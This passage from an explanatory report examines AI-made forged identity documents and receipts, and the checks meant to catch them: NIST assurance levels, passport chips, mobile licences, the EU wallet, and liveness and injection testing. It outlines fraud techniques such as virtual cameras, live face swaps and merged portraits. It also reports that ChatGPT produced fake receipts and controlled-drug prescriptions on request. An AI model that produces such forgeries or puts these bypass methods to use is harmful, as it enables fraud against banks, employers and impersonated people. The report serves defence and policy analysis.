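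WITNESS's main complaint is that responsibility falls in the wrong place. It accepts that the wording may be broad enough to cover AI developers, but argues that in practice the platforms that host content will have to recognise synthetic material without reliable marks from the tools that made it. Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection* makes the same objection. For forged documents, the criticism seems right about platforms but too pessimistic about generators, because a platform receives only the finished picture of a card, while a hosted generator also receives the user's request, which is far better evidence than anything a detector could extract from the picture.

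WITNESS also objects to relying on detectors that often mistake real material for synthetic and synthetic material for real. Its executive director, Sam Gregory, said that such tools "shouldn't be the basis for legal enforcement". The organisation would limit filtering before publication to material that software can identify reliably, such as known images of child abuse. False documents would presumably no longer be covered. This would matter little on social networks, where few forgers post their work, but it would be a real loss if it also released hosted generators from the duty to refuse requests for false documents.

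The amendment does not require anyone to tell users why a filter blocked their material or to let them appeal. WITNESS points out that the filtering duty was not in the draft released for public consultation, and that it covers violations of any Indian law. Platforms may block too much, since removing honest material harms them less than losing their legal protection. If a service suspends someone's account over a training exercise for bank staff, the rules do not guarantee them a way to contest it.

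WITNESS also worries that disclosing users' identities to people who complain could expose a journalist or an activist to a false complainant. It argues that victims should have to go through the police or a court. This would be a very small burden for victims of forgery, because someone who discovers a forged card in their own name will probably need to report it to the police anyway, and the police can then ask the service who made it.

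Finally, the required metadata has limited value to the people who check documents. It must identify the service that produced an image, but the rules don't set a common technical standard or require a signature on the metadata, as WITNESS notes. Each service could use its own format, which a bank would have to learn to read. Without a signature like the one UIDAI had added to its own cards eight years earlier, the bank couldn't tell whether someone had altered the metadata.

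## Identity assurance levels and chip-based documents

India leaves most verifiers to decide how carefully to check a card. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes three grades of strictness, called identity assurance levels, and a method for choosing between them. The current version is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025). Federal agencies must apply it to their online services, while banks and other private companies can choose whether to.

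### Choosing a level by the harm a mistake would do

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the part of the guidelines about choosing a level, tells an agency to assume an impostor has got into its service and rate the harm as low, moderate or high for each group of users. On a tax website, someone impersonating a taxpayer might see one person's return, while someone impersonating a system administrator might see everyone's. Low harm leads to identity assurance level 1 (IAL1), moderate harm to IAL2 and high harm to IAL3.

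A check can also do harm by shutting out honest people or collecting too much information about them. The agency has to weigh these harms, and may change the assurance level or add other safeguards if it records its reasons.

The guidelines grade documents as well as services. "Fair" evidence includes a phone account or a student card. A physical driving licence is "strong". "Superior" evidence contains data that the issuer has digitally signed, such as the data on a passport chip. The issuer must also have enrolled the holder in an attended process.

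| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | Services that show limited personal information and give users no direct way to commit fraud | Services where an impostor could change payment details or commit fraud | Administrator control, or access to many sensitive records |
| Evidence required | One item, which can be fair | One fair and one strong item, two strong items, or one superior item | Same as IAL2 |
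| Checking the document | Software, trained staff or a digital signature | Same, but an item counts as superior only if the service checks its signature | Same as IAL2 |
| Checking the details | Against the issuer's records or another reliable source | Same, or through the issuer's signature on superior evidence | Same as IAL2 |
| Tying the person to the document | A code sent to a confirmed address or phone, a login to a related account, or a face comparison | Similar methods, with stricter rules about codes | A session with a trained agent and a face or other biometric comparison |

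A bank account fits the description of IAL2 because an impostor could use it for fraud straight away. At every level, the service must check a government number, such as a licence number, and can't use quiz questions about an applicant's past to tie the person to the document.

### What the 2025 revision added on forged images

NIST lists controls for injection attacks and forged media among the main changes since the 2017 edition. These controls apply to every remote check that relies on a camera. The service must look for signs that the picture didn't come from a real camera, such as virtual camera software or a program imitating a phone. It must also analyse everything the applicant submits for traces of manipulation, and test its detectors on known fakes and genuine images. Staff who check applicants by video must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the person to pass an object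 in front of their face.

NIST recommends, but does not require, checking for the signatures of particular AI generators. It also decided against treating AI as a separate type of threat. That makes sense for document fraud, since most of these controls should work equally well on a fake made with Photoshop.

The guidelines require document-checking software to accept no more than 10% of fakes and reject no more than 10% of genuine documents. That is fairly strict, given that the best public AI model Das and colleagues tested accepted more than a quarter of fakes. The guidelines set no equivalent limit for detecting injected images. A service only has to measure how many its software misses and tell the organisations that rely on it if they ask. NIST acknowledges that these controls won't stop every attack.

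### An AI-made driving licence at each level

Suppose the bank from the first section followed these guidelines, and a fraudster used an AI image generator to make a photo of a driving licence with the fraudster's own face on it.

At IAL1, the licence is enough evidence by itself. The service has to photograph the document live, so the fraudster can't upload the file and must inject the picture into the camera feed or hold a print or screen up to the camera. If the service misses this and its document software only just meets the guidelines, the fake has up to a one in ten chance of passing. A licence for an invented person should still fail, because no licensing authority has a matching record, but one with a real person's name and licence number would match.

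Whether the fraud succeeds then depends on how the service ties the applicant to the licence. If the service sends a code to the phone or address on record, the code goes to the real person and the fraud fails. If it only compares the selfie with the portrait on the licence, the applicant passes, because both show the fraudster.

At IAL2, the fraudster needs more evidence. A phone account could be the second item, but the service would send a code to that phone, so the fraudster would need the victim's phone or an account opened in the victim's name at a phone shop with lax identity checks. Alternatively, they could submit two AI-made documents of types that the guidelines count as strong evidence. If the software accepted one fake in ten and its errors were independent, both would pass 1% of the time. But a generator that gets one fake past the software will probably get another through,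 so the real figure would be between 1% and 10%.

A picture of a passport could be one of those two documents, because a service that doesn't read the chip may count the passport as strong instead of superior. IAL2 also keeps the weakness in the face comparison, because the service may compare the selfie with the portrait on the document instead of the one in the issuer's records, and only a comparison with the records would expose the fraudster. If the service uses a code instead of a face comparison, it has to post the code to an address that an authoritative source has confirmed. That should stop a stranger, but not a relative who can open the victim's post.

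At IAL3, an image alone is not enough, because the applicant must attend a session with a trained agent, either in the same room or through a kiosk that the service controls. The fraudster would need a physical card that could pass inspection, including the fine security printing that Vinogradov found image models reproduce badly. A skilled counterfeiter who used a real person's details might still succeed if the agent compared the applicant's face only with the card, but the service keeps a biometric sample, such as a photo of the face, which police could later use.

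At all three levels, the service has to notify the person at a confirmed address after a successful check. A victim may therefore learn of the fraud within days, but the fraudster may already have used the account.

### Reading a passport chip with a phone

Many phones can read a passport chip through the antenna they use for contactless payments. The customer first photographs the passport's data page. The app needs the passport number, birth date and expiry date printed there to unlock the chip, so a stranger cannot read it through a closed bag. The chip then sends the holder's details, a digital portrait and the issuing country's signature.

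The app checks that signature much as UIDAI's reader checks an Aadhaar code, using a certificate that shows which public key belongs to the country. A valid signature proves that the data are genuine and unaltered but, as with Aadhaar, doesn't cover what is printed on the page. An AI-made picture of a passport fails the check because it has no chip to read.

The chip's signed data, like the data in an Aadhaar code, remain valid when copied. Someone who obtained them from a leaked company database, for example, could try to reuse them but would still have to pass a comparison with the owner's portrait.

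Some chips let a verifier confirm that they are the original. Each has its own private key, which never leaves the chip, and the matching public key is part of the data that the country signed. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, and only a chip with the private key can calculate the right answer.

With the toy keys from the Aadhaar example, the chip's private key is 7, its public key is 3, and all results are remainders after dividing by 33. The bank sends the number 5. The chip raises 5 to the seventh power and returns 14. The bank cubes 14 and gets 5, so it accepts the chip. Next time the bank sends 6, for which the right answer is 30. A copy that has only a recording of the earlier exchange returns 14 again. Cubing that gives 5 instead of 6, so the bank rejects the copy.

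The bank's computers should choose the random number and check the chip's answer, because a fraudster could tamper with an app on their own phone. The international passport standard makes this proof optional, so some genuine passports don't support it. NIST's guidelines don't appear to require it. They call for a check of the signature and the issuer's certificate, which a copied chip would pass. The only remaining barrier would be the step that ties the person to the document.

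Even when a passport's chip is original, the verifier still needs to check that the person presenting the passport is its owner, since it may be stolen. A passport has no PIN that only its owner knows, so NIST doesn't count possession as proof of ownership and also requires a face comparison or a code sent by post.

### Mobile driving licences

A mobile driving licence holds the owner's data on their phone. According to joint guidance from the staff of the banking regulators and FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, the issuer signs the data and ties them to one device with a cryptographic key. The holder has to unlock the credential with something like a PIN, a face or a fingerprint.

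An electronic check of a mobile licence proves that the data are genuine and that the phone is the right one, and gives some assurance that the owner is using it. A mobile licence is therefore enough at IAL2 without a selfie. A fraudster with only a picture of a licence lacks the key needed to answer the verifier's request. But a verifier who just looks at the licence on a customer's screen is relying on a picture, which an AI image generator could imitate.

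A face comparison is stronger evidence of who is present than unlocking, because a partner or flatmate may know the PIN. At IAL3, the agent must also compare the applicant with a portrait or another biometric.

US banks may accept mobile licences but don't have to. Under FinCEN's rules, a bank that accepts one must have the technology to extract the data and must consider any signs of fraud. Adoption still seems to be at an early stage. In March, NIST (2026) published a draft guide with example systems that organisations could copy, and called mobile licences an "emerging technology".

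### The EU wallet and the new rules for banks

The EU digital identity wallet is an app that holds a person's official identity data and, eventually, other credentials such as a driving licence. NIST's guidelines put the wallet's identity data in the superior category, along with mobile licences and passport chips.

| | Passport chip | Mobile driving licence | EU wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the signed data are | In the booklet | On the phone | In a wallet app on the phone |
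| Proof that the data aren't a copy | Only if the chip supports it | A key tied to the phone | A key tied to the wallet |
| Tying the person to the data | Face comparison or posted code | Unlocking the credential | Unlocking the credential |
| What the verifier receives | Everything on the data page, and the portrait | Can be limited to the details requested | Can be limited to the details requested |
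| Duty on banks to accept it for online identity checks | None in general | None in the US | In the EU, from late 2027 |

Every EU country has to offer at least one wallet by 24 December 2026, and some will probably miss the deadline. The EU's cybersecurity agency reported early in the year that no wallet had been deployed or certified, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). The agency also expected no technical standard for wallet security to be ready by the end of the year. The Council of the EU was more positive, reporting that every country was developing a wallet and rating this as the area of digital policy with the most progress. Both accounts can be right, since a country can make a lot of progress on a wallet before its citizens can use it.

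*eIDAS 2.0 Across EU-27* (2026), by B2Trust, a company in the identity business, points out that the law requires each country to have a certified wallet available by the deadline, but doesn't require every wallet to work across the whole EU by then. A German bank might therefore have to wait before it can rely on a wallet from a country that launched late.

Namirial's *Status-Check* (2026), also from a vendor, identifies enrolment as the first real test. Enrolment tests security as well as convenience, because a wallet issued to the wrong person would pass later checks, much as the false COVID certificates did.

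Sources disagree about when banks must accept the wallet. Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?* gives mid-2027, while GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* puts the date about a year after the wallet deadline. The later date fits the regulation, which gives private services 36 months from 24 December 2024, when the first technical rules came into force.

From 10 July 2027, a separate EU regulation on money laundering (2024/1624) will let banks identify customers by an identity document or by an electronic identity that meets one of the EU's top two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". Under standards that the European Banking Authority drafted in 2025, banks would have to use electronic identity for customers who apply remotely. They could accept a picture of a document only if electronic identity was unavailable or they couldn't reasonably expect the customer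 to have it. If the final standards keep this rule, checks based on a document photo and a selfie, which the ABN AMRO fraudster exploited, would become the exception in the EU.

### What regulators advise banks to do now

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, issued its advice on deepfakes on 18 September 2025, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025). Linklaters' *Singapore MAS sounds the alarm on deepfake dangers for FIs* lists the recommended measures, including checking documents for tampering, testing that the applicant is a live person, protecting the customer's device against injection attacks, and regularly testing the bank's own systems with simulated deepfake attacks.

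The simulated attacks may be the most valuable of these. OKX tightened its identity checks only after journalists got a $15 fake past them, and it could have run the same test itself. Linklaters, a law firm, calls the standards "extremely high" and notes that MAS left open how a firm should scale them to its own business, which matters for small firms that can't do everything at once. The advice has also spread beyond banks. *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, from Singapore's Ministry of Law, encouraged the precious metals and stones dealers that the ministry regulates to read the advice.

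The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, published *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* on 22 December 2025, according to Shufti's *5 Key Takeaways from the FATF Horizon Scan Report on Deepfakes*. It creates no new obligations, but describes how criminals combine victims' and suspects' details into "hybrid" identities to open accounts. It favours layers of checks, including more than one kind of liveness check at once.

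Some of the warning signs it describes appear only after the account is open, such as customers who withdraw money as soon as it arrives, or several customers using one device. These signs work however good the forgery was, and even when the fraudster used a genuine document, but some of the money may be gone by the time the bank notices.

In one of the paper's cases, a bank asked a company with suspicious transactions for photos of its premises. Software found that the photos' background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. Resistant AI recommends this kind of comparison to catch fakes sold in bulk.

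FATF warns that methods of detecting deepfakes can quickly become obsolete, yet much of its advice is about improving detection. It doesn't discuss passport chips, and chip reading isn't among the MAS measures that Linklaters lists. This is a serious gap, because better image generators can weaken a detector but not a chip check.

### Who pays for stricter checks

Under the 10% limit on wrongly rejected documents, if 10,000 honest customers each submitted one licence, the software could reject 1,000 of them and still comply. If each submitted two documents and the errors were unrelated, up to 1,900 customers would have at least one rejected. At ten minutes per case, staff would need about 317 hours to review them. The cost of this staff time would be on top of the identity-checking firm's fees, which are often negotiated privately and therefore hard to compare.

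Chip reading avoids most of these judgements because a signature is either valid or not. However, it excludes people without a document with a chip or a suitable phone. Only about half of Americans have a passport, and an ordinary US driving licence has no comparable chip.

NIST lists people whom strict checks may shut out, including older and disabled people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people without a bank account. It recommends offering them a "trusted referee", a trained member of staff who can consider other evidence. A service may also let someone who knows the applicant vouch for them, if that person passes a check at the same level or higher. Services must accept such vouching for children, but these arrangements are otherwise mostly optional. They also take more staff time than checks done by software, so a service under pressure to cut costs may not offer them.

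Using the EU wallet is voluntary, as the Estonian state authority RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* explains, so a bank will still need another way to admit customers without one. If it accepts a photo of an identity card instead, a fraudster will claim not to have a wallet and send a forged image. A branch visit or a code sent by post would be better, since either is a nuisance for an honest customer but a much bigger obstacle for someone trying to open 40 accounts in other people's names.

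Stricter checks can also reduce privacy. Coin Center's *Comment to FinCEN on AML/CFT Programs*, from a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, objects that Americans have to send financial firms images of their licences, passports and faces, although sophisticated criminals can easily forge them. Companies that collect these images also accumulate material that fraudsters could use. A wallet could protect privacy better by limiting what it shares, as the Aadhaar app does. Reading the chip could make leaks more harmful, because a verifier that checked only the signature would find a leaked file of signed passport data more convincing than a leaked photo.

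Many services stay at a low assurance level because customers give up when a check is slow or awkward. NIST partly accepts this, since one aim of IAL1 is to reduce the number of people who abandon their applications. A service can also have a financial reason to keep a weak check even when fraud does serious harm. Suppose a stricter check would drive away 300 honest customers worth $100 each to a bank, and stop 20 frauds, each costing the bank $500 and the person impersonated $3,000. The check would prevent $70,000 in fraud losses, but the bank would lose $30,000 of business to save $10,000 of its own money. It would probably keep the weaker check unless the law made it bear more of the victims' losses.

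## Selfie and liveness checks

A bank that keeps a weak check to avoid losing customers will usually still ask for a document photo and a selfie. The selfie is useful only if the bank can tell that the face in it matches the portrait on the document and belongs to a live person in front of the camera. Different software handles each task, and a fraudster who beats one check can still fail the other.

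### Does the face match the document?

Matching software finds the portrait in the document photo, converts the portrait and the selfie into sets of numbers describing each face, and scores how similar the two sets are. The bank accepts the pair if the score is above a chosen threshold.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested selfie and liveness checks in 2025 as part of its Remote Identity Validation Rally, a set of trials of commercial systems at a test centre in Maryland. The matching trial used consumer smartphones, 1,632 volunteers and systems from 16 vendors, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 met DHS's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals. Three systems rejected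 more than half of the genuine pairs, in which the selfie and the document portrait showed the same person, and some made errors as early as cropping the portrait out of the document.

DHS also tried impostors who were demographically similar to the document's owner. The median system's error rate was 11 times higher with them, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it acceptably low. Real impostors probably choose cards from people similar to themselves when they can. The Amsterdam fraudster used a woman's card, which is how the bank caught him. Good systems still make few errors with similar impostors. Shufti, one of the five vendors that met all the goals, says it had 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. At that rate, someone with a single stolen card would almost certainly fail, but a gang with thousands of them might succeed.

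### Is a live person there?

Face matching alone would accept a photo of the victim held up to the camera. Liveness checks, which can be passive or active, are meant to prevent this.

In a passive check, the customer does nothing extra while software examines the selfie or a short video for signs that the camera recorded something other than a live face. These signs include the edge of a phone or a sheet of paper, the interference pattern of a screen, and skin with the wrong texture. The check relies on the fake leaving a trace the software can recognise.

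In an active check, the customer has to do something on request, such as blink or turn their head. Some apps flash a sequence of colours on the phone's screen and check that the light reflected from the face changes to match. A recording of the victim can't pass unless it happens to contain the right response. The check relies on the fraudster being unable to predict the request or fake the response in time, so it gives little protection if the request never varies.

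AI has made these checks less reliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *GenAI and Deepfakes Drive Digital Forgeries and Biometric Fraud* lists animated selfies, in which AI adds movement to a still photo, and face swaps in live video. In a live swap, the victim's face follows the fraudster's head movements, so the fraudster can respond when asked to turn their head. Checks that shine coloured light on the face should be harder to fool, because the software would also have to show the right reflections at the right moment. Much of the software for these attacks runs on the fraudster's own computer, where no provider can refuse the request.

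### Fakes in front of the camera and fakes behind it

In a presentation attack, the camera films a mask, photo or tablet, so it also records any flaws in it. An injection attack bypasses the camera. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* lists four routes: software that poses as a camera, software that imitates a whole phone, sending files straight to the verifier's server, and, less often, hardware that intercepts the camera's signal.

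An injected video has no paper edge, screen pattern or silicone to find, so a detector that catches every mask in a laboratory may catch no injected videos. It could still look for traces of AI, but the video may be a genuine recording falsely presented as live. Entrust warns that fraudsters also replay stolen photos and videos of real people.

The verifier therefore has to examine the session as well as the picture, for instance by checking whether the app is running on a real phone with a real camera. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explores another source of evidence, the sensor readings a phone records while its owner takes a selfie. A phone in someone's hand moves slightly, unlike one lying on a desk. The tests used stand-ins for attacks rather than real injections, which the paper acknowledges falls short of a full evaluation.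 The drawback of all such evidence is that it comes from a device the fraudster controls.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard, sets out how to test and report the detection of presentation attacks, and CEN/TS 18099, a European specification, does the same for injection attacks. The current version of ETSI TS 119 461, which covers identity checks for European trust services such as companies that issue electronic signatures, requires independent injection testing under CEN/TS 18099. A bank buying a liveness product should ask for results under both ISO/IEC 30107-3 and CEN/TS 18099, because a pass under the first doesn't show that the product can detect injected video.

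### Two kinds of error

A liveness check can accept an attack or reject a genuine person. In the standards, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks accepted, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine people rejected. Raising the threshold for acceptance lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER, so either rate means little without the other.

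Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them are fraudsters. A check that catches 95% of fraudsters and rejects 2% of genuine applicants would stop 95 fraudsters and turn away 1,998 genuine applicants. The table compares this with a hypothetical, more lenient setting of the same check.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 95% | 80% |
| Genuine people rejected | 2% | 0.5% |
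| Frauds stopped, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Frauds accepted | 5 | 20 |
| Honest applicants turned away, out of 99,900 | 1,998 | About 500 |
| Share of rejected applicants who were frauds | 4.5% | 13.8% |

The strict setting stops 15 more frauds but turns away about 1,500 more honest people, or 100 for each extra fraud stopped. Few banks would think that worthwhile if all those people gave up. Most honest people would try again, but so would the frauds. With three attempts each and independent errors, only about one of the 99,900 honest applicants would fail every time, while 14 of the 100 frauds would get through at least once. Real errors aren't independent, since someone with a poor camera in a dark room will probably fail again.

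If fraud were more common, with 5,000 frauds among the 100,000 applicants, the strict setting would stop 4,750 of them and turn away 1,900 honest people, so most rejections would be correct. The same software could therefore be worth buying for a cryptocurrency exchange but not for a service that few people try to cheat.

### The US government trials

Before the Rally, DHS tested six active and 15 passive systems in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, with 660 participants and more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. On attacks with screens and printouts, the median system's error rate was 2% and the worst system's was 88%.

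Genuine users had more trouble with the active systems. The median active system passed 85% of them, with a range of 41% to 94%. The median passive system rejected none, although the worst passed only 62%. In the example above, a check that rejected 15% of genuine users would turn away almost 15,000 of them.

In the 2025 Rally, DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems. Eight of the passive systems rejected few enough genuine users to meet DHS's minimum standard, but only one caught enough attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds to process a selfie. An active system from Idemia Public Security also met every minimum standard. It accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and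 took users 23 seconds on average.

A system from Identy.io accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit. The company's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), adds that it was also the fastest active system and the one users liked best.

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much wrongful rejections depend on the conditions in which people take their selfies. In the DHS-funded study, researchers took selfies of 634 paid volunteers on three models of phone and ran them through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users. They counted how many systems wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on all three phones, and used a statistical model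 to estimate how a typical system would perform.

| Conditions | Systems that rejected under 3% of genuine users | Estimated rejections by a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Office-level light, with an app taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Near darkness, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One system rejected nobody in office light but rejected 66% of people who used an iPhone in near darkness. The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor. Customers open bank accounts in bedrooms at night on whatever phone they own, so a bank can expect results closer to the table's lower rows than to a vendor's advertised results.

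The study didn't include any attacks, so it can't show whether poor light also helps fraudsters. Poor light may help them indirectly. Howard and colleagues warn that a company facing complaints from honest customers will be tempted to loosen the settings, which lets more attacks through in good light as well. Most of the Rally's passive systems did well on honest users and badly on attacks, so their vendors seem to have already chosen loose settings.

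### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

A larger but narrower NIST evaluation, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 presentation attacks and 21,000 genuine images. NIST kept the images secret so that nobody could train on them. It also withheld descriptions of the attacks that most developers failed to detect, so the table lists some types as undisclosed. The table gives the best result that any algorithm achieved on still images of people impersonating someone else.

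| Attack | Attacks missed when rejecting 1% of genuine people | Genuine people rejected when missing 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen, with its edges in view | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, with its edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

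NIST suggests the middle column for uses such as automatic border gates, where attacks are rare and delays are expensive, and the right-hand column for access to bank accounts. A bank that wanted to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks would have to reject a fifth of its genuine customers, even with the algorithm that did best on this measure.

The figures overstate how well a typical algorithm performs, because each row shows the best of dozens and different algorithms came first in different rows. A bank buys one product and can't know which attack to expect. NIST found notable ability in only a small percentage of the algorithms. Every algorithm made more errors, sometimes far more, when the edges of the photo or tablet were out of view, which suggests that many rely heavily on spotting the frame. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best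 single algorithm on every type of impersonation. Some algorithms also did better with video.

The algorithms NIST tested are now three years old, and the Rally's better results suggest that the best products have improved since. NIST didn't test active checks, special sensors such as infrared cameras, or injection. The DHS liveness trials also concentrated on presentation attacks, so there is least independent public evidence about injection, the attack that a fraudster with an AI-made video is most likely to use.

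### Who gets turned away

Average error rates hide differences between groups. In the earlier DHS trial, active systems failed 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. Instructions to move the head or hold the phone at a certain distance may be part of the cause.

The evidence on race and sex is mixed. NIST found differences between groups for individual algorithms but no obvious pattern across them. A study of complete identity checks, summarised by the Digital Government Hub, tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. It found that two were equitable and two performed worse for certain groups. A bank therefore needs results for the product it intends to buy, not an industry average.

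A liveness check also needs to be tested on enough people. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* found that the government's selfie check rejected none of 148 diverse volunteers at the liveness stage. That is a good result, but a check that wrongly rejected 2% of people would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 148. The uncertainty is greater for any one ethnic or age group among them.

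### What vendors report about the trend

Companies that sell identity checks see far more real fraud than any government laboratory, but they choose what to publish and profit from alarm. The 165% figure for the rise in detected deepfakes (faces that AI has made or altered) comes from Entrust's November 2026 report. The report covers checks for Entrust's own customers between September 2025 and August 2026, when the company detected one deepfake every three minutes.

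That growth looks less dramatic next to Entrust's older figures. A 165% rise to one every three minutes implies one every eight minutes the year before, but Biometric Update's *Deepfake attacks now occur every five minutes* shows that Entrust reported a higher rate in 2024. If the counts are comparable, deepfakes fell and then rebounded, with a net increase of about two-thirds over two years. Entrust's estimate of deepfakes' share of biometric fraud also fell between its two previous reports, from 40% to 20%. Changes in its customers or its detectors could explain much of this variation.

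Entrust's injection figures also need care. It reports in one passage that the volume of injection attacks grew 224%, and in another that the rate rose 40%. Both could be true if the number of checks it ran more than doubled, but Entrust doesn't explain the difference. Injection attacks are probably increasing, since Smile ID, which sells identity checks in Africa, also reports heavy use of them. It detected more than 100,000 attempts a month in 2025, according to Africa Business' *AI Driving Unprecedented Fraud Scale and Sophistication* (2026). Nearly 90% of the fraud it blocked triggered signals from the phone software rather than image analysis alone. This supports checking the session, although a company can only count the attacks it notices.

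Entrust reported that document fraud fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, the lowest in the eight years it has published the figure. Physical counterfeits made up 61.1% of it. That doesn't show how many forgers used AI, because someone could print an AI-made design on plastic. In banking, 52% of fraud involved existing accounts rather than new ones, so a bank that checks liveness only when a customer joins would miss more than half of that fraud.

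### What liveness adds against each fraud

As with the AI-made driving licence, a forger who puts their own face on an invented card can pass the face match and the liveness check. Document-checking software has to catch this fraud, and it was the weakest of the three components in the DHS trials. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that of seven document systems in the Rally, one met the security target and a different one met the target for honest users.

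Liveness checks make this fraud harder to repeat, because a forger must use their own face or recruit someone else for each account. If one man opens 40 accounts under different names, the bank can search for his face among its customers. This search needs a much stricter threshold than matching a selfie to a card. With 100,000 existing customers and a false match rate of one in 10,000, each new applicant would falsely match about ten of them on average. A stricter threshold would miss some repeat applicants, and the bank would have to keep face data on every customer, but the search doesn't depend on how good the forged card is.

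An altered card gives much the same result if the forger has swapped in their own portrait. If a customer has changed only the birth date on their own card, the face is theirs, so the liveness check is irrelevant. A merged portrait, like those in the Hong Kong case that iProov describes, is designed to resemble both the owner and the fraudster, so a live fraudster may pass unless the bank compares the selfie with the issuer's copy of the portrait.

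Liveness checks matter most when someone presents another person's genuine document. Without one, a photo from the victim's social media account might be enough to pass the selfie check. A liveness check means the fraudster needs a convincing mask, a victim who looks like them or an injected video, all of which are harder to obtain than a photo. How much harder depends on the bank's defences against injection.

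Liveness checks cannot detect whether a customer is acting freely. A customer whom a scammer is coaching by phone can pass because the card is genuine and the live face matches it. Entrust reports that social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates a real customer or employee, is the fastest-growing kind of attack in its data.

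## Receipts, bills and other papers without a signature

A restaurant receipt has no face for a liveness check to compare, no entry in a government register and, in most countries, no digital signature. Utility bills, payslips, bank statements and paper prescriptions are nearly as hard to check, although they do name a person. The people who rely on these papers are often accounts clerks, landlords and pharmacists with a few minutes for each.

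### A San Francisco restaurant bill

On 29 March 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator, the venture capitalist Deedy Das posted on X a fake receipt, made with ChatGPT, from a well-known San Francisco restaurant. He wrote that too many real-world checks "rely on 'real images' as proof", according to Firstpost's *ChatGPT-4o can generate realistic fake receipts* (2025). Other users soon posted their own receipts. An entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, reports that users also got the generator to produce prescriptions for controlled drugs, but it doesn't mention a pharmacy that filled one.

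OpenAI's spokesperson, Taya Christianson, told TechCrunch that every image carried metadata marking it as AI-made and that the company acted against users who broke its rules. She defended allowing images of fake receipts, saying that OpenAI wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" and that such images could help teach financial literacy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* accepted that there were harmless uses but doubted that metadata would stop any fraud, because it is easily lost.

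ChatGPT treated identity cards differently, at least some of the time. When a reporter for Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) asked for a replica of a New Jersey driving licence that same week, ChatGPT refused and instead offered a generic card that was not very believable.

### Who counted the fakes

The most widely quoted figures come from AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims. It found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it caught in March 2025. By September they made up about 14% of the fakes, according to ICAEW (2025), the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales. By mid-May 2026 they made up 70.8%, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). AppZen attributed 1,471 AI-made receipts to 745 employees at 174 companies, who had used them to claim $148,143.

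That is about $850 per company. The percentages are shares of the fakes AppZen caught. AppZen's technology chief, Kunal Verma, says fakes of every kind are still "an extremely small percentage" of the receipts employees submit, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*. The rise doesn't show that there are more fakes, because the fakes AppZen caught earlier came from templates, and some of the same employees may have switched tools.

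The AI-made receipts averaged roughly $100, compared with $182 for those made from templates. AppZen believes people keep the amounts small to stay below companies' automatic approval limits. Alternatively, AI may have drawn in people who would never have bought a template and had only small expenses to invent. A few people had much larger totals. One employee submitted 45 fakes of just under $50 each, and the largest total for one person was $12,900.

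Veryfi, which sells document-reading software, put AI-made papers at around 15% of detected expense fraud by 2024, ICAEW reports, while AppZen says it saw none that year. Each company can count only what its own software labels as AI-made, among its own customers. The upward trend is probably real, since it follows the arrival of generators that can write legible text, but the level at any given date is uncertain. Press reports also often cite the $1 million in fraudulent invoices that the finance company Ramp flagged within 90 days. PYMNTS says Ramp's AI caught these invoices, which doesn't mean that AI made them.

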